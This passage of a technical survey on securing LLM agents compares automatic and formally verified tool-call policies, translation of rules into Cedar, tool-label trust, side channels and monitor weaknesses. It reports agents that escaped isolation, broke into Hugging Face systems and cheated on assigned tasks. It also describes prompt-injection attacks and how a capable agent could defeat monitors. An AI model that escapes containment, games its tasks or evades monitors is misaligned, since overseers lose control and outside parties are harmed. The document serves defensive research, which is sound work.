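These are averages over the five models. The test software refused every request for approval, so the figures apply to a user who never approves an attack. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so real users would probably let more attacks through. The attacks were also fixed in advance.

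### Automatic policies compared with human-revised ones

*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) compares policies written entirely by models with policies that people had revised. The paper uses diffusion language models, which start from random or blank text and refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing one word after another. Its system, CoDA, enforces the policy by removing forbidden tool names and arguments from the options at each step.

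GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote one policy per AgentDojo task, with no human help. Each model received the user's request and the tool definitions, but no outside data. People produced the human-revised policies by checking and changing a model's draft over several rounds. An attacking program had up to 100 attempts per scenario and used feedback from each attempt to improve the next.

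The table gives the results for DiffusionGemma, the more capable of the two main models tested. The ranges cover the three models that wrote policies, and the completion rates are for runs under attack.

| Setting | Attacks succeeding: no policy | Automatic | Human-revised | Tasks completed: no policy | Automatic | Human-revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 77.8% | 9.0–12.5% | 0% | 54.2% | 50.7–54.9% | 44.4% |
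| Slack | 95.2% | 0% | 0% | 62.9% | 48.1–51.9% | 66.7% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% | 25.2% | 60.0–65.7% | 68.8% |
| Workspace | 28.6% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 45.8–54.2% | 51.7% |

The automatic policies were too loose for banking and too strict for Slack. In banking, they let through about one attack in ten. The revised policies stopped all of them but lowered the share of tasks completed by about 6 to 10 percentage points. On Slack, both sets of policies stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with the automatic ones. Only 1.3% to 1.5% of AgentDojo's fixed banking attacks got past the automatic policies, so an evaluation limited to those attacks would have missed most of the weakness.

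Data-dependent tasks probably explain much of the banking gap. CoDA can restrict a payment to a recipient that the user named in the request. If the recipient appears only in a file or a transaction list, CoDA drops the restriction, and the model writing the policy must either forbid all payments or allow payments to anyone. "The person who sent me money last week" doesn't name the recipient, so an automatic policy that allowed the refund would also allow a payment to the outsider.

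The human-revised policies are an upper limit and not a realistic alternative, because Cardei and colleagues refined some of them using test results, which a user with a new request wouldn't have. They don't report how long the revisions took. Generating a policy automatically took 5 to 9 seconds on average and cost about 1 to 4 cents.

In an easier version of the refund task in banking, the user gives the account number and asks the agent to refund what that account sent. Claude Opus 5 wrote a policy that lets the agent look up transactions and send money only to that account. The model's stated reason was that the task requires sending back the same amount. But CoDA's banking rules can restrict recipients and new passwords, not amounts, so the policy would let a hijacked agent send that account any sum. Someone who read only the stated reason could easily miss that the policy doesn't limit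 the amount.

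## Turning written instructions into formally checked rules

Many organisations already have written rules for their agents. A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, may forbid refunds above a certain amount. Tool descriptions explain what each tool is for, and hospitals and airlines have policy documents originally written for their staff. These rules apply to every request, unlike a policy that a model writes for a single task, so it is worth spending some time turning them into formal rules. Several research groups use a language model to do most of this translation and formal tools to check the result.

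### From a policy document to Cedar

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate such documents into Cedar, an authorization language that Amazon Web Services released as open source. Each Cedar request has a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context, which holds details such as the arguments of a tool call. Rules either permit or forbid requests, and Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. A schema lists the actions and data fields that the rules may refer to, along with their types.

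The pipeline takes the system prompt, tool definitions and policy documents as input. Ordinary code builds the schema from the tool definitions, so a rule that refers to an invented tool fails the schema check. Gemini 3 Pro writes the Cedar rules, and two critics examine them. The "hard critic" is Cedar's own software, which checks the syntax and schema and looks for rules that conflict or have no effect. It can send errors back to Gemini 3 Pro up to three times. The "soft critic" is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compares the rules with the original text using a fixed rubric. The finished rules go to a monitor outside the agent. If the monitor runs into an error, it blocks the action.

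Mondl and colleagues tried this on the medical-records agent and the 88-rule policy from Hong and colleagues' study. One instruction in that policy is to retrieve only what's needed. Its translation, shortened here to one of the four tools it covers, is:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
    action == Action::"ToolCall::get_observation" &&
    context.input has _count &&
    context.input._count > 50
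};
```

One rule bars the agent from requesting more than 50 records at once. The developers chose 50 because legitimate queries in their data typically asked for 10 or fewer. But a doctor studying a patient's blood pressure over a year may need 60 readings, and the rule would block that request. The rule also allows an agent to fetch 50 irrelevant records and then fetch another 50 in a second request.

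The developers left other instructions out of the translation entirely. Comments in the published rules list several, such as avoiding direct identifiers in replies and not filling in details the user didn't give. These omissions matter more because the rule set begins by permitting everything that no other rule forbids. Cedar by default refuses any request that no rule permits, but this opening rule overrides that default, so the monitor allows any action that only an untranslated instruction forbids.

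### What the medical test measured

To test the rules, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the medical agent and counted how many contained a call that the rules would block. Some agents had used raw web requests, some had used tools with defined arguments, and some had also run with Hong and colleagues' handwritten monitor.

| Tasks | Agent's setup | Runs blocked | Runs blocked, among those that tried to change a record |
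|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Defined tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Defined tools and handwritten monitor | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Manipulative | Raw web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Manipulative | Defined tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Manipulative | Defined tools and handwritten monitor | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

A rule set that blocked every change would score 100% in the last column. Mondl and colleagues nevertheless present that column as the stronger result and conclude that their rules cover substantially more of the policy than the handwritten ones. On the ordinary tasks, which came from a benchmark of useful medical work, their rules blocked nearly every run that tried to change a record.

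The study didn't measure how many tasks an agent could finish under these rules. Hong and colleagues reported that the agent solved 67% of the ordinary tasks behind the handwritten monitor. If these are the same 300 runs, as the matching violation rates suggest, the Cedar rules blocked at least 67 runs in which the agent had solved its task.

Some of those blocks may be correct. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate who the patient is and get the user's confirmation before changing a record, and many recorded runs didn't include this exchange. A live agent could have asked for confirmation after a refusal and then continued, but a replay can't show this.

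The claim about coverage is also hard to check, because the paper doesn't say how many of the 88 rules the translation covers. Of the 39 prohibitions in the published set, 19 cite the policy document. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the other 20 in a separate step from the code of Hong and colleagues' server, to make the comparison fair. Mondl and colleagues say that Hong and colleagues had implemented 23 of the 88 rules by hand.

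### Learning rules from tools, traces and failures

In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts rules from tool specifications, then proposes changes based on examples of the agent at work. Traces of harmless tasks reveal rules that are too strict, and successful attacks reveal missing conditions. A solver called Z3 must accept the changes before they take effect. The model's instructions forbid exceptions for individual test cases and allow evidence from attacks only to tighten permissions, so an attacker's text can't be the reason for granting one.

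Before the rules are applied, software describes each tool call through a fixed set of records, each with a finite list of possible values. The rules refer to these records rather than to raw text. Some records are simple facts, such as whether the tool sends data out. Others need a language model's judgement, such as whether an argument came from the user, a trusted document, planted text or one of three other kinds of source. The three types of final rule are task permissions, which limit the tools a task may use; hard invariants, which apply to every task; and procedural obligations, which require an extra step, such as approval, in doubtful cases.

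Let *D* be the set of all possible records and *A* a safety property that the developers have stated, such as "no data leaves the system on the authority of planted text". Z3 searches for a counterexample:

a record *r* in *D* and a decision *v* such that the policy gives *v* for *r*, but *A*(*r*, *v*) is false.

If Z3 finds one, the model has to revise the rules. If Z3 shows that none exists for any of the stated properties, an administrator reviews the rules, which are then frozen. Because *D* is finite, this result covers every possible record, whereas the Alloy check of the calendar agent covered only short traces. But it does not guarantee that the records describe events correctly. If the model reads an attacker's account number in an email and records it as coming from a trusted document, the verified policy can allow the payment.

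The table shows results with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent. AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 longer tasks, many of which require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties.

| Tested on | Rules learned from | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No rules | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0% |
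| AgentDyn | No rules | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |

The rules work reasonably well on the kind of task they were learned from and very badly on other kinds. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an expected tradeoff for strict security, but an agent that completes a tenth of its tasks is of little use. Some of the final rules may be overfitted to the benchmark. For example, one stops the agent from checking the bank balance before it pays a bill unless the user's task calls for a balance check, though a careful assistant might well check first. The AgentDyn figures may also overstate how well the rules work, because they appear to include all 60 tasks, some of which probably helped shape the rules.

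### Three meanings of "verified"

Both groups call their policies formally verified, and a reader could easily take this to mean that software has proved that the rules match the instructions. "Verified" can mean any of three things:

| Meaning | What someone has to supply | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is well formed | A schema | A parser and type checker |
| The policy is consistent and satisfies stated invariants | The invariants | A solver such as Z3 |
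| The policy matches the prose | An agreed meaning for the prose | Nothing yet, with certainty |

Cedar's software verifies that the pipeline's rules are well formed and looks for contradictions among them. Z3 proves that ActGov's rules satisfy particular invariants, but neither tool reads the original instructions.

An example from Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, shows how much this leaves open. A company lets its finance managers make payments during business hours and at no other time. The invoice must also have been approved, except when the manager is working from the corporate network. A model might plausibly translate this into two rules:

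```
permit (principal in Role::"FinanceManager",
        action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.businessHours && resource.approved };

permit (principal in Role::"FinanceManager",
        action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.corporateNetwork };
```

Given a suitable schema, this is valid Cedar, and the two rules don't contradict each other. Suppose the company has also stated as invariants that only finance managers can pay and that nobody outside the corporate network can pay an unapproved invoice. A solver would prove both. But a manager on the corporate network can now issue payments at two in the morning, which the company's rule forbids. The exception was meant to lift only the need for approval, but because it is a separate rule, it also lifts the restriction on hours.

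*H* stands for business hours, *A* for an approved invoice and *N* for the corporate network. The company wants *H* ∧ (*A* ∨ *N*), but the translation gives (*H* ∧ *A*) ∨ *N*. The two formulas differ in only two of the eight possible cases, those outside business hours on the corporate network, with or without an approved invoice. A solver would find the mistake immediately if someone had stated the invariant "no payments outside business hours", but anyone who thought to state it would probably have noticed the mistake anyway.

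The published medical rules contain a similar mistake. One rule forbids the agent from marking an order as urgent unless the user asked for urgency. Another, taken from the server code, forbids any stated priority other than "stat", the medical term for "immediately". Together they block every order marked "routine", so the agent can place a routine order only by leaving the priority blank. The policy document requires only that the priority reflect what the user said. Each rule passes type checking, and a search for contradictions may not find the mistake because some orders still go through.

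### When prose and policy agree

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment as the standard for a correct translation. The prose *N* and the formal policy *P* must agree on every authorization decision in every state that the system can reach:

for every reachable state *s* and every request *e*, *N* allows *e* in *s* if and only if *P* allows *e* in *s*.

This requires *P* to allow only what *N* allows, or the agent could do something forbidden. *P* must also allow everything *N* allows, or the monitor would block legitimate work. The two finance rules meet the second requirement but fail the first, while the pair of rules about urgent orders fails the second.

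Software can't check mutual entailment directly, because it would need an exact list of what *N* allows, which is what the translation is meant to produce. English sentences can also have several reasonable readings. A second model can judge whether the policy matches the prose, as the pipeline's soft critic does, but its answer is only probably right. If both models misread a sentence in the same way, the second will approve the first one's mistake.

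Even a perfect translation would reproduce any errors or omissions in the policy document, which is someone's attempt to describe part of *W*, the set of traces the user would accept. The 88 medical rules, for example, came from a language model and an automated hazard analysis, so no hospital had confirmed that it wanted them.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* splits the problem into three open parts: grounding, checkability and synthesis. Grounding means giving the prose *N* an exact meaning that software can evaluate. Checkability is the question of whether restricting the form of *N* or the policy *P* could make comparing them reliable. Synthesis means translating *N* into *P*. The translation should come with a limit on how far *P* can differ from *N* and be easy to update as *N* changes.

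### Words with no formal definition

Grounding is hardest for rules such as "do not share sensitive data" or "do not take harmful actions", because no tool definition has a field for "sensitive" or "harmful". A home address is harmless on a delivery form but dangerous if a stalker gets it, and even people who know the situation can disagree about cases in between. Someone has to replace "sensitive" with a condition that software can evaluate, and that condition always covers a slightly different set of cases.

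The medical rules show several ways this goes wrong. The policy allows access to health records only for patient care, and the translated rule checks that the `purpose` argument reads "patient care". But the agent fills in that argument itself, so a hijacked agent can pass the check by writing those words.

Another rule blocks prescriptions until the user has confirmed a review of the patient's allergies. It tests a field called `user_confirmed_allergy_check`, which code outside Cedar sets when an earlier message from the user matches a pattern of words that includes "allergy", "checked", "reviewed" and "none". If any one of these words is enough, a doctor who writes "none of her results are back yet" would be recorded as having confirmed the review, and reading the Cedar rule alone would not reveal the error.

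Rules written in ordinary words can also be translated wrongly. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who shares an unreleased album through an app, with a rule that band members may download any track. If the schema stores each user's role as text, the rule becomes a check that the role is "band member", and members of any band can download the album. If the schema instead links the album to its band and the band to its members, only members of that band can download it. Vatsa and colleagues point out that later checks can't detect the first mistake because they all use the same schema.

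### Checking one sentence at a time

Vatsa and colleagues' system, also called AutoCedar, tries to make the comparison with the prose more reliable by breaking it into small pieces. A model proposes the schema one item at a time, and then a short Cedar condition for each sentence that contains a requirement. It also proposes a map of how the sentences combine. For the album, the map records that the ban on downloading tracks under embargo applies to the producer as well as to the band. If the document doesn't say whether its list of permitted cases is complete, the system prompts for an answer. A person or another language model reviews and approves each piece.

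Software then calculates two limits from the approved pieces. The floor *F* contains the requests that the final policy must allow, and the ceiling *C* contains all those it may allow. The policy is acceptable if:

*F* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *C*.

Cedar's solver decides both inclusions exactly, for every request that the schema can express. If one fails, the solver can usually give an example, such as a download the policy allows but shouldn't. The model then repairs the policy, but it can't change the limits to make the check pass. This is mutual entailment, except that the policy is compared with the approved pieces instead of the prose and has some freedom where the document leaves a case open. The remaining uncertainty is whether the reviewer was right to approve each piece.

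Most of the difficulty seems to lie in producing the formal target. When Vatsa and colleagues supplied it, AutoCedar found a policy that met it in all 221 tasks of their benchmark. In a separate test with 200 reference policies, AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference in 178 cases (89.0%), compared with 132 (66.0%) when the same model wrote the policy directly.

They also tested requests based on documents from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's schema couldn't express 46 of the 316 requests, but its policy decided all but 2 of the other 270 correctly. Choosing the vocabulary caused far more of AutoCedar's failures than writing the rules did. With direct generation, the schema could express 253 requests, and the policy decided only 109 of them correctly.

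### How often translations are wrong

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* covers 38 studies published since 2022 and identifies specification as the field's bottleneck. Models nearly always produce valid formal language, but it often has the wrong meaning. On the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard planning language. Its output was valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model trained for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. For rules about the order of events, the survey found no study with an error rate below 10% outside narrow domains.

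The survey itself rates the PDDL figures as very low certainty, because they come from one benchmark. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a planning problem isn't an access rule. But Zhou and colleagues found much the same gap with current models and Cedar. They gave each model 375 written requirements, each with a schema, and used a solver to check the resulting policies against floors and ceilings, along with checks that each workflow remained possible:

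| Model | Valid Cedar | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on similar cases | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on similar cases | 99.7% | 48.0% |

On average, the policies from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 passed more than 70% of the individual checks for each requirement. Most policies were therefore largely correct, but a monitor enforces a policy's errors along with its correct rules.

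These figures probably overstate how often the leading models misunderstand a requirement. AutoCedar generated the checks, so a policy based on a different but reasonable reading counts as wrong. The two Qwen models had been trained on thousands of examples made the same way and could have learned AutoCedar's usual interpretations as well as better logic. Each model also had only one attempt and no solver feedback, whereas AutoCedar lets a model repair its mistakes.

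Breaking the work into steps also helps with other policy languages. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) translates access rules into Rego through separate stages that extract the parts of each rule, check them against a schema and generate tests. Of its policies, 50.3% compiled and passed all their tests, compared with 15.3% for the baseline. The system got the meaning of prohibitions right in 87.5% of cases, compared with 37.5% for the baseline.

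None of these results provides the limit on divergence that synthesis requires. They are averages over test cases, so they don't guarantee that the next document will be translated accurately. An organisation that translates its own policy has no reference version to compare the result with, so it can't tell whether its translation is accurate.

### Does reviewing take less work than writing?

Someone therefore has to review the generated rules, and the case for automatic translation depends on reviewing them being less work than writing them. None of these studies timed both tasks. ActGov's administrators reviewed its rules, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how long that took. Mondl and colleagues argue that security engineers can audit Cedar because it is readable, but they didn't test this. Comments in their rules record several rounds of corrections, including one that replaced a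 rule that had blocked urgent orders even when the user asked for them. Mondl and colleagues don't report who found these mistakes or how long the corrections took.

*Soteria* comes closest to measuring how much work a model's draft rules save. Its researchers spent a few hours per benchmark checking the draft and writing the missing rules, but they didn't time anyone writing the same rules from scratch. They are also experts in formal methods, unlike most hospital administrators.

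ActGov offers a rough comparison of rules written with and without human review. The agent completed 60.0% of AgentDyn tasks with the reviewed rules and 53.3% with rules DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote with no human involved. Attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time in both cases. When two other models wrote the rules, completion fell to about 30%. But the reviewed rules came from a stronger model, GPT-5.5, which also had more data and twice as many rounds of revision, so these results don't show whether human review caused the difference.

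Reviewing rules probably takes less time than writing them when the rules are short and each appears next to its source sentence, as in AutoCedar. AutoCedar also records which rules depend on which sentences, so when a document changes, people have to review only the affected parts. But someone still has to approve each piece, and a long document produces many, so reviewers may tire of them just as users tire of permission prompts. Having a model approve the pieces removes that work, but then no person has checked what the rules mean. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of developers said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and a substantial share found it harder to review than human-written code.

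Missing rules are harder to spot than wrong ones, because a reviewer who reads the policy sees only the rules that are there. Showing the reviewer specific requests might help. A solver can compare two translations of the same document and produce a request on which they disagree, such as a payment from the office network at two in the morning. A finance manager could say at once whether that payment should go through, without knowing Cedar. This method would miss any mistake that both translations share, and nobody has measured how many of these questions someone would have to answer for a real policy document.

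## What must be trusted for the guarantee to hold

Even a policy that matches the user's wishes perfectly governs only tool calls, while the user cares about what those calls do. Let *E*(*e*) be all the effects that a call *e* has when it runs, and *B*(*e*) the effects that the policy's author believed it could have. The proof protects the user only if:

*E*(*e*) ⊆ *B*(*e*) for every call *e* that the policy allows.

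Suppose `send_money` also posts each payment to a feed that the user's contacts can read, and the policy's author didn't know this. The monitor allows the refund, and the contacts learn whom the user paid. The proof is still valid because no forbidden call ran.

### Who vouches for a tool

Policy authors usually learn what a tool does from its description and labels, which the toolmaker writes. In the Model Context Protocol, toolmakers can attach four hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026). If a tool has no hints, the software running the agent is supposed to assume the riskier answer to each question, but not all software does so strictly.

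A dishonest toolmaker can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. The protocol therefore requires software to distrust such hints unless they come from a trusted source. In practice, most software trusts a tool because the user chose to install it. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted richer labels for trust and sensitivity, similar to those Doshi and colleagues want, but a toolmaker could lie in those too.

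Descriptions can also be wrong by accident, for instance when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 17,030 tools. It flagged 1,907 of them (11.2%) as mismatched. Of the 2,214 servers they collected (programs that offer tools through the protocol), 35% had at least one such tool. Three examples show what a policy author might miss:

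| Description | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Converts a local PDF file to text | Uploaded the file to an outside service |
| Submits an order to an exchange after the user explicitly approves | Submitted the order without asking |
| Repeats a message | Added a secret key to the reply |

Someone who believed the second description might leave out a rule requiring approval. Most mismatches are less dangerous. In the most common kind, the description claimed abilities the code lacked, which often just makes a task fail. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects.

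Checking tools before publication would help, especially since 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches. The researchers' checker prompts the model twice, first on whether the description fits the code and then on whether the two conflict. If the answers disagree, the model resolves the disagreement. On 400 tools that people also examined, 96% of the checker's warnings were correct, and it caught 97.5% of the mismatches.

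The second figure overstates the checker's performance, because half of those 400 tools came from the small group it had already flagged. Among the 200 it had passed, people found 5 mismatches. At that rate, it missed about 380 mismatches across the whole collection and caught only about 83% of them. This estimate is rough because it rests on five cases, but a certificate based on this checker clearly wouldn't be a proof. The checker also follows a tool's code only three function calls deep, and a toolmaker can publish an update after the tool passes the check.

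Certification could still make labels more reliable. Doshi and colleagues hope that software will eventually verify some labels against the code. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) reports that some developers already use directories of vetted outside tools, and that users can test other tools in a sandbox before giving them real data. Digital signatures are of limited help because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, authentication establishes where something came from but doesn't show that it is safe or correct.

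It's often better to enforce a tool's label than to trust it. If a PDF converter runs in a sandbox with no network access, it can't upload the file, whatever its code contains. If the converter relies on uploading the file, the conversion fails, but the file stays private. Sandboxing works for effects that the operating system can block, such as network connections and changes to files. It can't ensure that a bank's server pays the account named in the call.

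The label that the monitor checks must also belong to the tool that runs. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that when two servers offered tools with the same name, the code editor Cursor always ran the one listed first, even when the model chose the other. A monitor that checked the model's choice would have approved one tool while Cursor ran another.

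### Effects that the rule's author did not foresee

Complete mediation has to cover actions that happen as side effects of other actions. Claude Code used to allow a common network command without asking for approval. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, planted text could make the agent use that command to leak private data.

A much larger failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during internal security evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet through a shared service meant for installing software.

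In both cases, *B*(*e*) left out something that the allowed action could do. Blocking all unapproved network traffic covers side effects nobody anticipated, provided that no permitted service can forward traffic for the agent. A longer list of forbidden commands wouldn't reliably solve the problem, because its author would have to anticipate every side effect of everything left off the list.

Engineers also have to choose where to put the monitor. An agent that operates a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking at certain coordinates is of little use. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where a purchase looks different from a search. But it relies on website developers to specify what those messages mean.

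Christodorescu and colleagues add that a monitor shouldn't rely on an earlier authorisation, because circumstances may have changed. An "always allow" rule has this problem unless its conditions still describe the cases the user had in mind.

Passing work between agents creates another gap in the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues, whose three connected CaMeL agents leaked job applicants' details, also prove that the problem is general under mild assumptions about what the agents can do. If agents call other agents as tools and any tool in the group returns untrusted data, the group can stray from the plan set by the user's request, even if each agent keeps to its own plan. Connecting two secure agents therefore requires a new proof covering the combined system, or a protocol that carries labels between them.

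### Models inside the trusted computing base

Several of the methods for reducing human work give a language model part of the monitor's job. What remains provable depends on which part:

| The model's job | What the proof still covers | What one mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Write the policy | Every call obeys the policy as written | Permit harmful calls throughout the task |
| Answer a yes-or-no check | Every call obeys the rules that apply even if the answer is always yes | Let a bad call through |
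| Approve a release of private data or an endorsement | Exceptions stay within the limits on the model's authority | Leak the data, or let an attacker's text direct later calls |

If the model that writes the policy sees only trusted text, an attacker can't influence which mistakes it makes, but may still be able to exploit them. If 1% of policies are too loose, an attacker who sends the same malicious email to 10,000 users can expect about 100 of them to have a loose policy.

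A model that checks actions while the agent works may have to read the attacker's text, which the attacker can tailor to fool it. Developers can measure how often such a model fails, but the results can vary widely. Auto mode's measured miss rate, for example, ranged from about 6% to 81% depending on the test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that no one can prove the model's decisions correct without an exact specification of what it should allow.

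Adding a second model may help less than expected, because attackers can prepare text against each model separately and combine the results, and the two models may share the same weakness. Two checkers that each missed 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01% only if their misses were independent.

Deterministic facts can correct some of a model's errors. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct mistakes by a voice assistant. The refund policy that ties the recipient and amount to a single bank record has a similar effect, because the agent can't refund a payment that has no bank record, though it can still choose the wrong one.

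The damage from a mistaken endorsement depends on the system. Garby and colleagues prove that in their language, endorsing untrusted data leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact, so a mistake could cause a wrong payment without exposing secrets. In Prudentia, the same mistake could also expose secrets.

### Harm without a forbidden call

Some harm can happen even when the policy, labels and monitor all work as designed. One cause is a side channel, which reveals information through something other than the content of a message, such as how long a step takes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a program that repeats a harmless web request a secret number of times, so anyone who can read the website's access logs can learn the number by counting the requests. The software can limit repetitions, combine the requests into one, or ask the user first.

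If the monitor blocks a call only when a secret has a certain property, a refusal reveals one bit of information about the secret. Most information-flow guarantees allow a one-bit leak, but Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL runs its checks inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels. With unlimited retries, a hostile program could extract a whole secret one bit at a time, needing about 14 attempts for a four-digit PIN.

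Other side channels don't involve the agent's actions. *PolicySniff* (2026) studies someone who shares a graphics processor with the model and infers something about its policy by measuring their own programs. Rules about tool calls can't prevent this, because the agent makes no tool call for the monitor to check. Developers can prevent some of these leaks by keeping sensitive work on separate hardware.

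Permitted messages can also contain false information. Nikolaou and colleagues note that planted text can still change the value of a variable in CaMeL. The monitor can use labels to block a payment to an untrusted account number, but it can't check whether a summary is true.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare quotes from three builders and email a summary to their partner. Hidden text in one quote causes the agent to write, falsely, that the other two builders have no insurance. The partner was allowed to read all three quotes, so the email breaks no rule, but the couple may hire the wrong builder. Stopping most of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out would similarly have required someone to judge content. The software could warn the couple that the summary came from untrusted sources, but they would still have to check the quotes.

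Finally, the agent can make an honest mistake within the rules, such as refunding the wrong person when two people sent money last week.

### Would a robust model be enough?

One objection to formal enforcement is that attacks are becoming rare, so users will soon lose more to blocked tasks than to attackers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. FIDES's checks and hidden data lowered one model's score on banking tasks by 40 percentage points. A robust model may also detect a false claim in a builder's quote or ask which refund the user meant, and a monitor can do neither.

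For many tasks this seems right. Suppose an attack succeeds in one task out of 100,000 and costs the victim $1,000. The average loss is one cent per task, and few people would accept an agent that often fails at its tasks to avoid that loss. But a company that ran ten million such tasks a day would have about 100 thefts a day, and a hospital may be unable to accept even one leak of its records. Enforcement is most valuable when a single security failure does great harm or can't be undone.

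The evidence for robustness is also narrower than the zero suggests. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers had 15 attempts:

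| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 5.5%, so Opus 5 is an improvement. But GPT-5.6 Luna is the model that never obeyed a planted instruction in 160 undefended AgentDojo runs. A model can look immune to one set of attacks and fail often against another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct chat attacks, but failed more often against attacks through tools and outside content.

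Buyers can't always check how robust a model is. VentureBeat found published prompt injection tests covering four kinds of use for Claude Opus 4.8, one for GPT-5.5 and none for Google's Gemini 3 models. Schneier welcomes the progress in specific cases but maintains that prompt injection can't be prevented in general.

An agent that resists planted text can also still act against the user's wishes. No outside attacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes their behaviour largely to attempts to cheat on their assigned tasks, so resistance to attackers' instructions wouldn't have stopped them. Better training might have, but it would need to prevent misbehaviour from every possible cause.

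*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends combining robust models with enforcement. An attacker must then both fool the model and find a harmful action that the policy allows. The monitor also limits the damage if the model is less robust than it appeared in testing.

### Could a capable model defeat the monitor?

The opposite objection is that no monitor will stay secure once models become good enough at finding security flaws. A capable agent can attack the theorem's assumptions from inside the system, quickly and with help from other agents. At OpenAI, agents found previously unknown flaws and shared their discoveries. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon, so the guarantee may become least reliable when people need it most.

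A more capable agent still can't break a rule while those assumptions are true, but it is better at finding one that is false. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many opportunities the system gives it. OpenAI's agents could run code, their evaluation asked them to exploit software, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. The refund agent, by contrast, can only supply arguments to three functions. Those functions still have to withstand malicious input, but engineers can check them far more thoroughly than a large shared service.

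Machine-checked software can further reduce the number of false assumptions. The Lean proof by Garby and colleagues rules out a class of programming mistakes in their interpreter, but not in the operating system, the hardware or the tools, and a capable agent might escape through a flaw in one of those.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the Hugging Face incident shows a failure to apply known principles, including complete mediation, and doesn't show that containment can't work. That is fair, but a missing check is easier to identify after a break-in than before one. The paper acknowledges that containment is hard to build and validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

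Its stronger argument is that developers can tighten a policy without losing earlier protection. If a new policy *P*′ allows only traces that the old policy *P* allowed (*P*′ ⊆ *P*), everything *P* excluded remains excluded, as long as enforcement works correctly. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because fixing one unwanted behaviour may bring back another.

Containment can also give people time to intervene, but only if they notice the warnings. OpenAI says one of its teams saw agents gain forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, about two weeks before the break-in. Faster action might have prevented the break-in.

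The objection remains strong for agents that write and run their own code on shared systems. These agents can reach so much formally unverified software that their developers also need good reasons to trust the model.
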